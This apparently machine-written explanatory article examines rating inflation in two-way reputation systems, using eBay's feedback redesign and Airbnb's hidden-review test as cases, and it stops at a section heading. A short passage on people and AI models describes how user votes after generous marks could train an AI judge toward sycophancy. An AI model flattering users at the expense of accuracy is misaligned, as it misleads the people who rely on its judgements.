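# Rating inflation when evaluator and evaluated score each other

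## How two-way rating can raise scores, and how to detect it

After an Uber ride, the driver and passenger rate each other from one to five stars. Some pairs agree before the ride to give each other five. Livan, Caccioli and Aste (2017) call this the "5 for 5" practice in *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks*. People who later read those ratings learn nothing from them about the ride.

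In a two-way rating system, two parties score each other. Uber and Airbnb use such systems, as do universities where teachers grade the students who evaluate them and companies where managers and staff appraise one another. Economists who study online markets usually call them "two-sided reputation systems". Sterner (2026) explains in *Biases in online reputation systems* that they appeal to both parties because each wants protection against an untrustworthy counterpart. For example, a host may worry that a guest will damage the flat, while the guest may worry about the flat's condition. The drawback is that each party has to score someone who is also scoring them.

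Rating inflation means that scores are higher than the rater's actual judgement, or that they rise over time without better performance. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) similarly define "reputation inflation" in online marketplaces as the part of a rise in ratings that is not due to greater satisfaction. They separate out satisfaction because average scores also go up when service improves.

### Higher scores and lost information

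Inflation does not always do harm. Sterner writes each posted rating as a sum,

observed rating = true reputation + error,

and the damage depends on what the error looks like. Suppose every rater adds half a point for everybody. Anyone comparing two sellers finds that the half points cancel, so the ranking stays as it was, and a reader who knows the custom can subtract it.

Even uniform inflation can erase differences between performances, because the scale has a maximum. If raters add half a star to performances worth 4.6 and 4.9, both end up at 5. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, call this crowding at the maximum "top-censoring", and the difference can't be recovered from the scores afterwards. Raters also rarely inflate every score equally. If they add a point only for people who can retaliate, the ranking begins to reflect who can retaliate. Collecting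 more ratings does not fix this, because random errors average out but errors that lean in one direction do not.

### Five causes, and silence

Retaliation is giving a low score because one received a low score. For example, a buyer complains about a scratched lamp, and the seller gives the buyer a low score despite being paid promptly. Retaliation itself lowers scores, but the fear of it raises them when a buyer who expects it praises the lamp instead of complaining. The seller can retaliate only after seeing the complaint and knowing who made it. *Engineering Trust* (2012), a study of eBay's feedback system, traces retaliation there to the rules on when users gave feedback and who could see it. Hiding the scores for a week or two protects less if the two parties will meet again, since the one who received a low score can retaliate next time.

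Two-way rating also lets people exchange favours, giving a high score in return for one they have received or hope to receive. The Uber pact is an explicit exchange, but more often the exchange is unspoken. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) reports that numerous eBay sellers told their buyers that they always left feedback after a successful sale and hoped the buyer would do the same. The conditions are similar to those for retaliation but a little looser, because a rater who hopes for a high score can give one before the other side has scored anything. The other side must be able to identify the rater to return the favour.

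Reluctance to harm leads a rater to withhold a low score because it would hurt the person or system rated, even if they cannot retaliate. For example, a passenger gives five stars to a driver who got lost twice, because with three stars the driver might lose the job. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* lists both this guilt and the fear of retaliation as drawbacks of leaving bad feedback. Reluctance to harm can persist even when the rater is anonymous, doesn't know the other's score and is certain never to meet the driver again, because it requires only that the rater cares what happens to the other person and believes the score will affect it.

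Rapport is personal warmth between the parties that makes a rating more lenient. It requires only contact between them. For example, a guest who spent the evening talking with the host might overlook a cold shower when rating the stay. A lack of rapport can also lower a rating. The trade outlet PYMNTS relayed an observation that some Uber drivers give lower ratings to passengers who don't chat enough.

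Outcome-induced bias occurs when a rater scores an evaluator higher because the evaluator judged them favourably. For example, a student who got an A might remember lectures as clear that a classmate who got a C remembers as muddled. The rater has to know or guess the verdict before giving a score. The rater isn't bargaining, and the student with the A would give the same rating even if the teacher were never going to read it. Rapport and outcome-induced bias therefore fit awkwardly under the definition of inflation, because the rater may sincerely believe a judgement that friendship or a good grade has swayed. Only an independent observer would notice that the judgement is too kind.

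Average ratings can rise without anyone giving a false score if unhappy buyers are less likely to leave ratings than happy ones. Suppose 80 of 100 buyers are happy, and half of the happy buyers but only one in ten of the unhappy ones leave a rating. That makes 40 good ratings and 2 bad ones, so the public record is 95% positive even though only 80% of buyers were happy. The real imbalance can be larger. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated that eBay buyers who had not yet heard from the seller posted feedback 67.7% of the time when satisfied and 2.6% of the time when mildly dissatisfied. People may stay silent because they fear retaliation, don't want to harm the other party, or can't be bothered.

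### Why matching scores prove little

If people trade favours and reprisals, the two scores within a pair should be correlated. Resnick and Zeckhauser found a very strong correlation between what buyers and sellers on eBay posted about each other, but pointed out that it is hard to read much into it. When a parcel gets lost in the mail, both sides are unhappy and each may blame the other in good faith, so two honest complaints look the same in the data as a complaint and a reprisal.

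Differences between people create a second kind of false agreement. Some raters are lenient and tend to score everyone high, and some people deserve high scores from everyone. Two lenient and competent colleagues will give each other excellent marks even if neither expects anything in return.

The standard way to clear away this second problem is the social relations model, which the psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, introduces it with a small puzzle. In a team of four, A trusts B a great deal. Perhaps everyone in this team trusts everyone, perhaps A is a trusting person, perhaps B is trustworthy, or perhaps A trusts B in particular. The model gives each possibility its own term. In the notation of Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations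 confirmatory factor analyses*, the score that person i gives person j is

y_ij = β + p_i + t_j + r_ij

where β is the mean of all scores, p_i is how far i tends to score above or below that mean as a rater, t_j is how far above or below it others in general score j, and r_ij is the leftover, the part that belongs to i's view of j alone.

Suppose people in an office score each other out of ten, and the mean score is 7. Ann rates others generously, and Ben is slightly stingy. Their colleagues consider Ann exactly average and Ben slightly better than average.

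| | Ann scores Ben | Ben scores Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 7 | 7 |
| Rater's leniency | +1 | −0.5 |
| Rated person's general standing | +0.5 | 0 |
| Expected score | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Actual score | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Leftover | +1 | +1 |

Ann and Ben have each given the other exactly one point more than their habits and reputations predict, even though Ben's 7.5 is lower than Ann's 9.5. A single pair could be due to chance, so the analyst calculates the difference between the actual and predicted scores in both directions for every pair and checks whether the two differences correlate. A positive correlation, called dyadic reciprocity, means that when i is unusually kind to j, j tends to be unusually kind to i. Kenny (2021) distinguishes it from generalised reciprocity, in which people who like others in general are also generally liked by others.

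To separate Ann's leniency from Ben's merit, the method needs Ann's scores for several people and several people's scores for Ben. The usual arrangement is a round robin, in which everyone in a group rates everyone else. A group of four produces only twelve scores in six pairs, so researchers typically pool many small groups. In a block design, the group splits into two sides and each person rates everyone on the other side, which would suit a set of teachers who all share the same students. Kenny warns that the method cannot be used if each person belongs to only one pair, as with married couples. It works well for work teams, and *Getting Ahead While Getting Along* applied it to teammates' ratings of one another as leaders and followers. Online markets are a poor fit because a buyer rates only the handful of sellers they deal with.

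Nestler and colleagues note that with one score per pair, nobody can separate a true leftover from measurement error. Ann might have entered her extra point by mistake. Asking several questions, or asking on several occasions, helps separate the two. Independent errors tend to weaken a correlation between leftovers rather than create one, so a clear positive result deserves more trust than a null result from noisy data.

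The model does not remove the effect of the lost parcel. The loss spoils the dealings of one pair, so it shows up in both leftovers, where it looks like reciprocity. The two +1s in the table could reflect a trade of favours, a friendship, or two people who do their best work together. The model also cannot detect inflation that everyone practises. If the whole office adds two points out of reluctance to harm, the mean rises from 5 to 7 and the leftovers do not change.

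Detecting that kind of inflation requires an outside benchmark, such as a score from someone who is not scored in return. Two sides' ratings can also match because they shared the same experience, and separating that from reciprocity requires changing what raters can see. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that when Airbnb tested hiding reviews until both sides had submitted theirs, retaliation and reciprocation decreased, and ratings fell as a result. Shared experience is a poor explanation for that drop, because a bad stay upsets both host and guest whether or not reviews are hidden.

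### Comparing real ratings with rewired ones

In many online systems, each user rates only a few others, and only as positive or negative. Livan and colleagues built a network version of the test for such data. They applied it to three sites: Slashdot, a technology news forum where users label each other friend or foe; Epinions, a consumer review site where users mark each other as trusted or distrusted; and Wikipedia, where the data coded interactions between editors on 563 politics articles as positive or negative. They kept only users who had given and received at least ten ratings, and counted how often a positive rating was matched by one in the other direction.

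They then shuffled who rated whom. If Carl endorsed Dora and Erik endorsed Fay, the computer may swap the targets, so that Carl endorses Fay and Erik endorses Dora. Everybody still gives and receives the same number of positive and negative ratings, and so keeps the same reputation, but who rated whom is now largely random. A stricter version of the shuffle also preserves how much each pair of users agrees about third parties, to account for like-minded people liking each other.

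| Share of ratings returned in kind | Slashdot | Epinions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, real network | 41.3% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| Positive, after rewiring | 2.3–2.5% | 2.3–2.5% | 3.0–3.3% |
| Positive, after stricter rewiring | 4.8–5.0% | 4.6–4.7% | 3.5–3.6% |
| Negative, real network | 15.9% | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Negative, after stricter rewiring | 9.1–9.6% | 7.3–7.9% | 8.6–9.2% |

Users on all three sites return positive ratings far more often than chance would predict, and shared taste explains little of this. Once the shuffle allows for shared taste, users return negative ratings more often than expected only on Slashdot, where they openly declare each other foes.

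It is harder to say how much of the mutual endorsement is distortion, and Livan and colleagues concede that they cannot separate malicious reciprocity from the benign kind. The baseline is probably also too low, because rewiring creates endorsements between people who may never have encountered each other, whereas real contact tends to be mutual. If Carl has read Dora's posts, Dora is more likely than a stranger to have read Carl's, so some of the gap between 5% and 41% must come from mutual contact. Calling someone a friend is also less comparable to a quality score than a five-star rating for a taxi ride is.

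The study also measured how returned ratings affect reputations, defined as positive ratings minus negative ones, divided by all ratings received. On Slashdot, an average returned positive rating contributed 0.0355 to its recipient's reputation, and an unreturned one 0.0323. Under this formula, a single rating counts for more when its recipient has few others, so returned ratings must go disproportionately to people with short records. Newcomers have the most reason to trade ratings because they gain the most from one more endorsement. Deleting about 3% of the returned positive ratings on Slashdot, 8% on Epinions and 11% on Wikipedia was enough to close the gap. Random deletion would backfire as a policy, however, because users who expect to lose their returned ratings have less reason to rate anyone.

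### The main remedies

Each common remedy removes one of the conditions that inflation needs. Simultaneous reveal, also called double-blind feedback, hides both ratings until both parties have submitted or a deadline passes, so neither can respond to a score they have not seen. One-sided rating stops one party from rating, or at least from rating badly, but loses the information that party had. Anonymity, or publishing only averages over many raters, stops the rated party from working out who gave a low score. Private feedback goes further by hiding the rating from both the rated party and the public. It can also make raters less reluctant to harm the other party, provided they believe that the platform will not punish anyone because of it. Payments and reminders are meant to get more people to leave ratings. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, count such review incentives among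 the newer improvements, although Sterner cites studies in which buyers who received a discount gave kinder reviews in return. Dellarocas and Wood would also have platforms publish the number of transactions that drew no feedback, so that readers can draw their own conclusions.

None of these remedies addresses every cause of inflation. Sterner reports the economist Michael Luca's argument that people still have a reason to be nice under simultaneous reveal, because future partners can read their past reviews, and a guest with a record of harsh ones may find hosts less welcoming. Rapport can still raise scores under any rule about who sees what. A platform or school can prevent outcome-induced bias only by collecting the score before raters learn their own result, which is easy for a single transaction but hard for a course with weekly marks.

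### People and AI models

Language models now both give and receive ratings. People who use a chatbot can vote an answer up or down, or pick the better of two, and developers can use those votes for preference training, which adjusts a model to produce what raters prefer and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. A teacher or a conference may also give essays or papers to an AI judge, a language model used to score the output of a model or a person. Developers use AI judges to grade other models too, and sometimes to grade the output of the judge's own model. A person can therefore receive a mark from a model and then vote on how good the marking was. If people vote more favourably after a generous mark, as outcome-induced bias would predict, preference training on those votes would push the model towards more generous marks. This is one possible route to sycophancy (a model's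 tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy), and it could happen without the model remembering any user, fearing reprisal or expecting anything in return.

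## eBay's two-way feedback and its redesign

eBay introduced feedback in February 1996, a few months after the site's first auction. At first any user could comment on any other, but from 2000 only the buyer and seller in a transaction could rate each other. Each could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating with a short comment. eBay published the rating immediately, so whoever had not yet rated could read it before deciding how to respond. From 2004 the two could also agree to withdraw their ratings. Apart from that, a rating stayed up unless a court ordered its removal or the buyer had failed to pay.

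eBay summarised each user's record in a feedback score, the number of positive ratings from different trading partners minus the number of negative ones. The score pooled what a user had earned as a buyer and as a seller. Buyers therefore had a reason to protect it, since about 65% of the traders in one sample in *Engineering Trust* had done both. Sellers had much less to judge than buyers did. The buyer paid before the seller shipped anything, so by the time the parcel left, the seller usually knew whether the buyer had behaved well. The buyer still had to hope that the item would arrive and match its description.

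### Which side rated second

The economists Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels, who also advised eBay on its redesign, analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 for *Engineering Trust*. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87.4% of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51.4% of the time when the buyer had not. The difference was smaller for buyers, who left feedback 74.1% of the time when the seller had already done so and 68.4% of the time when the seller had not.

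A seller who returns a buyer's praise does little harm, and the habit adds satisfactory deals to the record. Signs of retaliation appear in the content of the ratings and in which party rated second.

| | Buyer rated second | Seller rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Share of pairs where both ratings were positive | under 30% | over 70% |
| Share of pairs where both ratings were bad | under 15% | over 85% |

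"Bad" here covers negative, neutral and withdrawn ratings. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rank the deals identically and 0 when they are unrelated.

If matching ratings came only from shared bad luck, such as a parcel lost in the mail, it should matter little who rated first. A buyer who paid promptly deserves a positive rating whatever happens to the parcel, whether the seller rates first or waits. Sellers who rate first often do so when the payment arrives, before the parcel can go missing, but that timing alone should not make honest ratings match less often.

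The timing also suggests retaliation. Sellers who left a negative rating after receiving one from the buyer typically did so within 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days when the buyer's rating had been positive. Buyers seem to have understood the risk. In over 70% of the cases where the buyer complained and the seller's rating was positive, the buyer had waited until the seller could no longer respond with a rating.

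Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, provide a sharper comparison from eBay's internal records for electronics. In deals where the buyer left a bad rating, only 8% of sellers who had already rated the buyer had given a bad rating. When the seller saw the buyer's bad rating first, 37% responded with a bad one, 5% with a positive one, and 58% left nothing. About 88% of the sellers who responded therefore left a bad rating, and the increase from 8% is hard to explain by shared disappointment with the deal.

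Both ratings were bad in less than 1.2% of all the pairs in *Engineering Trust*. Retaliation can still matter when it is this rare, because traders who fear it may not leave the bad rating that would provoke it.

### Trading a negative rating for a withdrawal

Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with. A seller who received a negative rating could leave one for the buyer and then propose that they both withdraw their ratings. In 2007 an online advice column recommended this tactic, telling sellers to retaliate for leverage and then phone the buyer.

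Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, used 573,567 transactions from June 2007 to check whether the tactic was common and whether it worked. About 16% of buyers' negative ratings disappeared within roughly four months. Mutual withdrawal accounted for about 45% of all removals, but eBay also deleted ratings for other reasons, such as a buyer's failure to answer a claim of non-payment. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for a withdrawal 39% of the time, compared with 16% of the time for sellers who had not responded with a rating.

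However, retaliating sellers' requests for withdrawal succeeded less often. *Engineering Trust* had listed a better chance of withdrawal among the motives for retaliating, so this result weakens that part of the explanation. Sellers who retaliate may be worse at negotiating, or an unfair negative rating may make an already annoyed buyer too angry to cooperate. Retaliation could still have appealed to sellers who believed the advice.

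Bolton and colleagues then built a laboratory market in which the buyer could refuse to pay and the seller could deliver poor quality. After rating each other, both had a chance to correct what they had done wrong. An option to withdraw negative ratings, meant to encourage such corrections, instead made ratings more strategic and trading less trustworthy. The damage was limited because some buyers refused to go along with the strategic rating, even when refusing left them worse off. The problem largely disappeared in a version where only sellers could cheat and only buyers could rate.

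### Dissatisfied buyers who left no rating

In one of the *Engineering Trust* samples, 67% of 742,829 eBay users had a perfect feedback record. But Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. They fitted a model of rating behaviour to 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002 to infer how traders who left no feedback had felt.

The 21% estimate relies on some strong assumptions. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) points out that it assumes people who leave a rating tell the truth. A buyer who posts false praise out of fear therefore counts as satisfied, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how the model relates silence to satisfaction, and nobody asked the silent buyers. Coin collectors may also be fussier than people buying everyday goods such as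 phone chargers. The figure suggests that the public record missed a lot of dissatisfaction, but it is not a precise rate for the whole site.

It also doesn't establish why the buyers were silent. Dellarocas and Wood attribute much of the silence to fear of retaliation. Consistent with this, *Engineering Trust* cites a field experiment on eBay in which sellers who took an unfair share of the gains from a trade received significantly less feedback than those who split them evenly. But people who dislike confrontation would behave the same way.

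### Two ways to remove the threat

The economists considered two changes that would leave eBay's existing records usable. The first was to reveal the buyer's and seller's ratings of each other at the same time. The second was to keep the old two-way ratings and add a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace to an individual.

Simultaneous reveal has two drawbacks. A seller can no longer prompt a buyer to rate by leaving praise first, so fewer satisfied buyers may leave feedback. A seller who expects a complaint can also delay its publication until the deadline by not rating the buyer, while continuing to cheat others.

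The extra one-sided rating avoids both problems, but it might produce contradictory records. A cautious buyer could post public praise and a harsh anonymous score for the same deal, and newcomers might not know which to believe. The economists decided early on against abolishing ratings of buyers, which would have been the surest way to stop retaliation, because buyers sometimes misbehave and many people built up a good record as buyers before they started selling.

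### Markets that already used other rules

MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace that eBay bought in 2001, already hid ratings for 21 days after each transaction. *Engineering Trust* compares it with eBay, and the difference looks large.

| | eBay US (open) | eBay Germany (open) | MercadoLivre (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 74.8% | 77.3% | 71.1% |
| Buyers' ratings that were bad | 1.4% | 1.9% | 18.7% |
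| Sellers' ratings that were bad | 1.2% | 1.1% | 29.2% |
| Correlation in whether both rated | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Brazilian buyers complained about ten times as often, at a rate close to Dellarocas and Wood's 21%. Sellers complained even more than buyers did, which suggests that many deals in Brazil really did fall through, so the higher rate may not be due to more honest feedback alone. Payment, postal services and local habits also differed. Matching scores again prove little, since the two ratings in Brazil agreed more closely than on the American site even though neither side could see the other's.

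RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for software contracts, switched from open ratings to simultaneous reveal in May 2005, citing the threat of retaliation. The monthly correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 in the 15 months before the switch to 0.21 in the 21 months after. Programmers received fewer ratings, while buyers received slightly more.

Average scores did not change significantly in either direction. If fear of retaliation had been inflating the programmers' scores, removing it should have lowered them. Perhaps retaliation on RentACoder had made the two sides' ratings match without raising them much, or perhaps the unhappiest buyers still didn't rate. When Airbnb later tested hiding reviews, ratings did fall.

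Buyers left less feedback in one-sided systems. On Amazon's German site, where other sellers could not see ratings of buyers, buyers rated about 36% to 41% of purchases, roughly half the rate on eBay. On eBay's Chinese site, ratings from buyers who had not verified their identity did not count towards the seller's reputation. Those buyers left feedback 3.1% of the time, compared with 15.0% for verified buyers, although they may also have been newer and less committed to the site.

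### The laboratory market

To compare the two proposals under equal conditions, the economists recruited 192 students in Cologne in April 2007. Each session ran for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item from one seller, and each buyer had a private valuation between 100 and 300 units of experimental money. After the auction the seller chose a quality q between 0 and 1. With a price p and a buyer who valued the item at v, the payoffs were

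seller: p − 100q

buyer: qv − p

Suppose a buyer who values the item at 200 wins it for 150. If the seller delivers full quality, each gains 50. If the seller delivers nothing, the seller gains 150 and the buyer loses 150. The seller's only selfish reason to deliver is that future bidders will see the seller's record. Participants rotated between buying and selling, and their ratings carried over between roles, as on eBay.

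The computer transferred the payment automatically, so a buyer could not misbehave in the deal. A seller's negative rating therefore could not be a fair response to the buyer's conduct, whereas in the eBay data it might have been.

Each participant traded under one of three sets of rules. In the open market, anyone who had not yet rated could see the other trader's rating and respond with their own. Under simultaneous reveal, no one could rate after seeing the other's rating. The third market kept the open ratings and added a five-point quality rating from the buyer, which the seller saw only as part of an average. Leaving feedback cost one unit, to represent the effort.

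| | Open | Simultaneous reveal | Open plus one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gains from trade, compared with the open market | – | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

In the open market, the correlation between buyer and seller ratings reached 0.90 when the seller responded to the buyer's rating, much as it had on eBay. Revealing both ratings simultaneously reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. A seller who has delivered poor goods can guess that the buyer will leave a bad rating, and may retaliate in advance.

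Buyers became stricter under both alternatives, mostly about middling quality. They punished very poor quality and praised perfect quality under all three sets of rules, but they gave lower ratings to anything between 40% and 99% when retaliation was harder. This made the scores more useful. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality (at least 90%) in the open market, and about an 80% chance under either alternative. A buyer could expect to profit from trusting a seller in the open market only if the seller's score was at least 6, but a score of 1 was enough under either alternative.

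Traders in the open market realised only 47% of the possible gains. Prices, quality and total gains rose significantly with the added one-sided rating. They also rose under simultaneous reveal, but not significantly. Each set of rules had only eight independent groups of traders, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also left out the seller's ability to delay bad news, which would make simultaneous reveal look better than it is. The student buyers also sold, so they had more to lose from a bad rating than an eBay user who only buys. That probably exaggerates how much either remedy would help on the real site.

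### The changes of 2007 and 2008

eBay chose the added one-sided rating. It tried the system in several countries from March 2007 and extended it worldwide in May. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings.

Some buyers hid their complaints in the new detailed ratings. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star, about 15% left a positive conventional rating for the same deal, and at two stars 30% did. This helped them avoid retaliation. When a buyer combined one-star detailed ratings with a positive conventional rating, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% when the conventional rating was negative.

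Still, averages of one or two stars made up slightly less than 2% of detailed ratings, far below the 21% of buyers who may have been dissatisfied. A mildly dissatisfied buyer might take off only one or two stars. And buyers could leave detailed ratings only alongside a conventional one, so those who preferred to say nothing publicly left no detailed rating either. The conventional ratings hardly changed.

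In January 2008 eBay went further, announcing that from May sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none. The company said buyers were more afraid than ever to leave honest feedback, and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers. It also abolished the mutual withdrawal of ratings, though it soon let sellers ask buyers to revise up to five ratings per thousand received.

Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users through the change. Among those who mainly sold, the share of positive conventional ratings immediately dropped by about 0.7 percentage points, then recovered. Users who mainly bought saw no such drop. One would expect this if buyers had been holding back complaints and sellers then gave them less to complain about.

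The study measured service with the detailed ratings because the 2008 rule did not change how they worked. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Sellers' averages were so tightly bunched that this small rise was like moving from the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers in the lower half improved by 0.09 stars and those in the upper half by 0.03.

Two findings count against the possibility that ratings rose simply through inflation. Klein and colleagues found almost no upward trend before the change, and Hui and colleagues found that formal disputes fell by 17% alongside a 50% fall in the rate of negative ratings. Buyers file disputes to seek redress, so disputes are a better outside check than more star ratings, which can be favours to the seller. However, neither study had a comparable market without the rule change, and both cover the start of a recession.

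### Better behaviour or fewer bad sellers

The two studies reach conflicting conclusions about why service improved. Klein and colleagues found no significant increase in the rate at which sellers left eBay, and concluded that existing sellers had tried harder. Most complaints in a sample of 470 older negative ratings were about problems a seller can often fix with little effort or expense, such as poor communication or an item that never arrived.

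Hui and colleagues object that this sample consisted of sellers already active a year before the change, who were less likely to quit than newcomers. They also count the mix of sellers as better when a bad seller's sales fall from a hundred to twenty, even if that seller never leaves. They estimate that such shifts in the mix account for 49% to 77% of the improvement.

Their range is wide partly because the result depends on the order of the steps in the calculation. In their example, a bad seller with a 10% complaint rate falls from 40% of the market to 20%, while a better seller grows from 60% to 80% and cuts its complaint rate from 5% to 1%. Overall complaints fall from 7% to 2.8%. If the change in market shares is counted first, it lowers complaints to 6%, which is 24% of the improvement. If the better seller's improved service is counted first, complaints fall to 4.6%, and the change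 in market shares explains the remaining 43% of the improvement.

Hui and colleagues had data on every electronics transaction and could see when sellers were doing less business, so their account of how the mix of sellers changed is more convincing. When their method was applied to Klein and colleagues' own data, changes in the mix still accounted for 48% to 58% of the improvement. But sellers who stayed also improved in both studies.

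The ban made a seller's praise for a buyer almost useless to other sellers, and buyers had less reason to seek it. The share of transactions that buyers rated fell from 68% to 62%, while the share that sellers rated rose from 70% to 78%.

### What an inflated score can still reveal

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) argue in *Learning from Online Ratings* that eBay's scores were useful even though about 97% of ratings were positive. In their model, each seller is either high or low quality, and each purchase gives the buyer a good or bad experience that shifts the buyer's belief about the seller's type. Buyers are more likely to rate when they have learned a lot from a purchase, and less willing to report a bad experience than a good one. The economists set some of the model's values from a survey of American online shoppers and fitted the rest to the records of sellers who joined eBay in March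 2011. After 25 transactions, which yielded about 17 ratings, the model identified the seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

Biased ratings can still distinguish good sellers from bad ones. Suppose a good seller satisfies 90 out of 100 buyers and a bad one satisfies 50. Half of the happy buyers leave a rating, but only a tenth of the unhappy ones do. The good seller receives 45 positive ratings and 1 negative, and the bad seller receives 25 positive and 5 negative. Both records look better than the service was, but only 2% of the good seller's ratings are negative, compared with 17% of the bad seller's. A reader who knows how reluctant people are to complain can easily tell the two sellers apart.

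That last condition matters because a newcomer may think 83% positive is a decent record. Sorting sellers into two types is also much easier than ranking several good ones. The data cover the period after the 2008 ban, so they don't show that scores were equally informative while sellers could retaliate, and the laboratory results suggest they were not. Buyers remained reluctant to share bad experiences after the ban, and scores in an online labour market kept rising even where the rules prevented retaliation. In the model's simulations, persuading buyers to report bad experiences would speed up learning almost as much as making everyone rate.

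### eBay's current rule

Sellers still cannot leave negative feedback for buyers, according to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, a guide for online sellers. eBay's *Feedback misuse policy* for Britain also bars them from attaching a negative comment to a positive rating.

More recently, eBay has begun to rate sellers on buyers' behalf. Since March 2026, according to eBay's *Feedback policy* for Australia, a seller automatically receives a positive rating if a tracked order arrived on time and the buyer has neither reported a problem nor left feedback. In the United States, eBay adds the rating seven days after delivery and counts it towards the seller's score, according to 3Dsellers' *Automatic positive feedback for all eBay US sellers*. Under the Australian policy, eBay also stopped removing negative and neutral ratings in some disputes over returns in May 2026. Value Added Resource's *Other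 Shoe Drops On eBay Automatic Positive Feedback* reports sellers' fears that abusive buyers will extort them by threatening bad ratings.

Automatic positive ratings fill in the missing ones, but they count every buyer who leaves no rating as satisfied. If each of these buyers in the example above triggers a positive rating, the good seller ends up with 99% positive and the bad seller with 95%, although half of the bad seller's customers were unhappy.

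## Airbnb's test of hiding reviews until both sides have written

In 2014 Airbnb, a site where people rent out homes and spare rooms to travellers, tested simultaneous reveal on a random share of its hosts. eBay had considered the same remedy but set it aside, and had banned sellers from criticising buyers. A similar ban on hosts criticising guests would have been hard to justify, because hosts let strangers sleep in their homes and want to know how those strangers behaved elsewhere. VentureBeat's *Airbnb tweaks review system so guests don't fear retaliation from hosts* quotes the company's explanation that people who mixed praise with criticism worried about getting "an unfairly critical review in response".

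### The experiment and its private questions

Before the test, a host and guest had 30 days after checkout to review each other, and Airbnb published each review immediately. From 8 May 2014, one third of hosts had hidden reviews, which appeared only once both sides had written or 14 days had passed. Another third kept open reviews but also had only 14 days, so the shorter deadline doesn't affect a comparison of these two groups. Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015) describe this design in *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, a draft they labelled preliminary. They analysed only the first stay at each listing, about 120,000 stays, because a review of one stay can affect who books the next.

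Guests wrote a public review and gave an overall rating of one to five stars. They could also send the host private comments. Airbnb also asked guests whether they would recommend the listing, but never displayed the answer. Hosts wrote a public review of the guest, said privately whether they would recommend the guest, and gave stars for communication, cleanliness and respect for the house rules. Airbnb didn't display those stars either.

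Guests' recommendations, which Airbnb does not display, give a rough check on their public reviews. Over 97% of the guests who left a review recommended the listing, so most of the praise on Airbnb was probably sincere. But more than a fifth of the guests who would not recommend the listing still gave it four or five stars.

About 74% of guests' ratings on Airbnb were five stars, compared with 31% on the travel site TripAdvisor and 44% on Expedia. Fradkin and colleagues doubt that two-way rating explains most of this gap. A much smaller share of Expedia's customers leave reviews, and travellers may expect less from a spare room than from a hotel.

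### Fewer one-star ratings, more criticism

Holtz and Fradkin summarised how hidden reviews changed the number of each kind of review.

| Change under hidden reviews | Written by guests | Written by hosts |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | +2% | +10% |
| Reviews with negative text | +12% | +17% |
| Five stars | 0% | +8% |
| Four stars | +6% | +23% |
| Three stars | +17% | +28% |
| Two stars | +12% | +28% |
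| One star | −31% | −11% |

These percentages appear to be calculated per stay, not per review written. Hosts gave 8% more five-star ratings, but the share of host reviews with top marks in every category fell from 82% to 81%, according to the appendix to the 2021 paper by Fradkin and colleagues. Both can be true only if the 8% increase includes the extra reviews that hosts wrote.

Most of the 17% rise in hosts' negative text came from hosts writing more reviews of every kind. According to the appendix, the share of host reviews with negative text rose by only 0.18 percentage points from about 3%, a relative increase of roughly 6%. Guests wrote only slightly more reviews, so most of their 12% rise in negative text reflects more critical writing. The share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

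A computer program identified the negative texts, and it wrongly labelled 9% of a test set of guests' top-rated reviews as negative. Many of the 13% may therefore have been mislabelled, in which case real criticism grew by more than the table shows.

The average guest rating fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. This understates how many ratings had been distorted, because increases and decreases partly cancel out in the average. Suppose that under open reviews, 3 guests in 1,000 answer a host's criticism with one star for a stay they thought was worth four, and another 21 give five stars to a stay worth four because they fear retaliation. If hiding the reviews leads all 24 to give four stars, the total gains nine stars and loses 21, so the average falls by 0.012 stars, close to the drop Airbnb saw.

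The mix of reviewers also changed, since some people wrote only because their review would be hidden. Fradkin and colleagues used each person's history and trip details to estimate who would have written under either rule. Among those people, one-star ratings still fell and negative text still increased, so new reviewers can't explain the whole pattern.

### Signs of retaliation and returned favours

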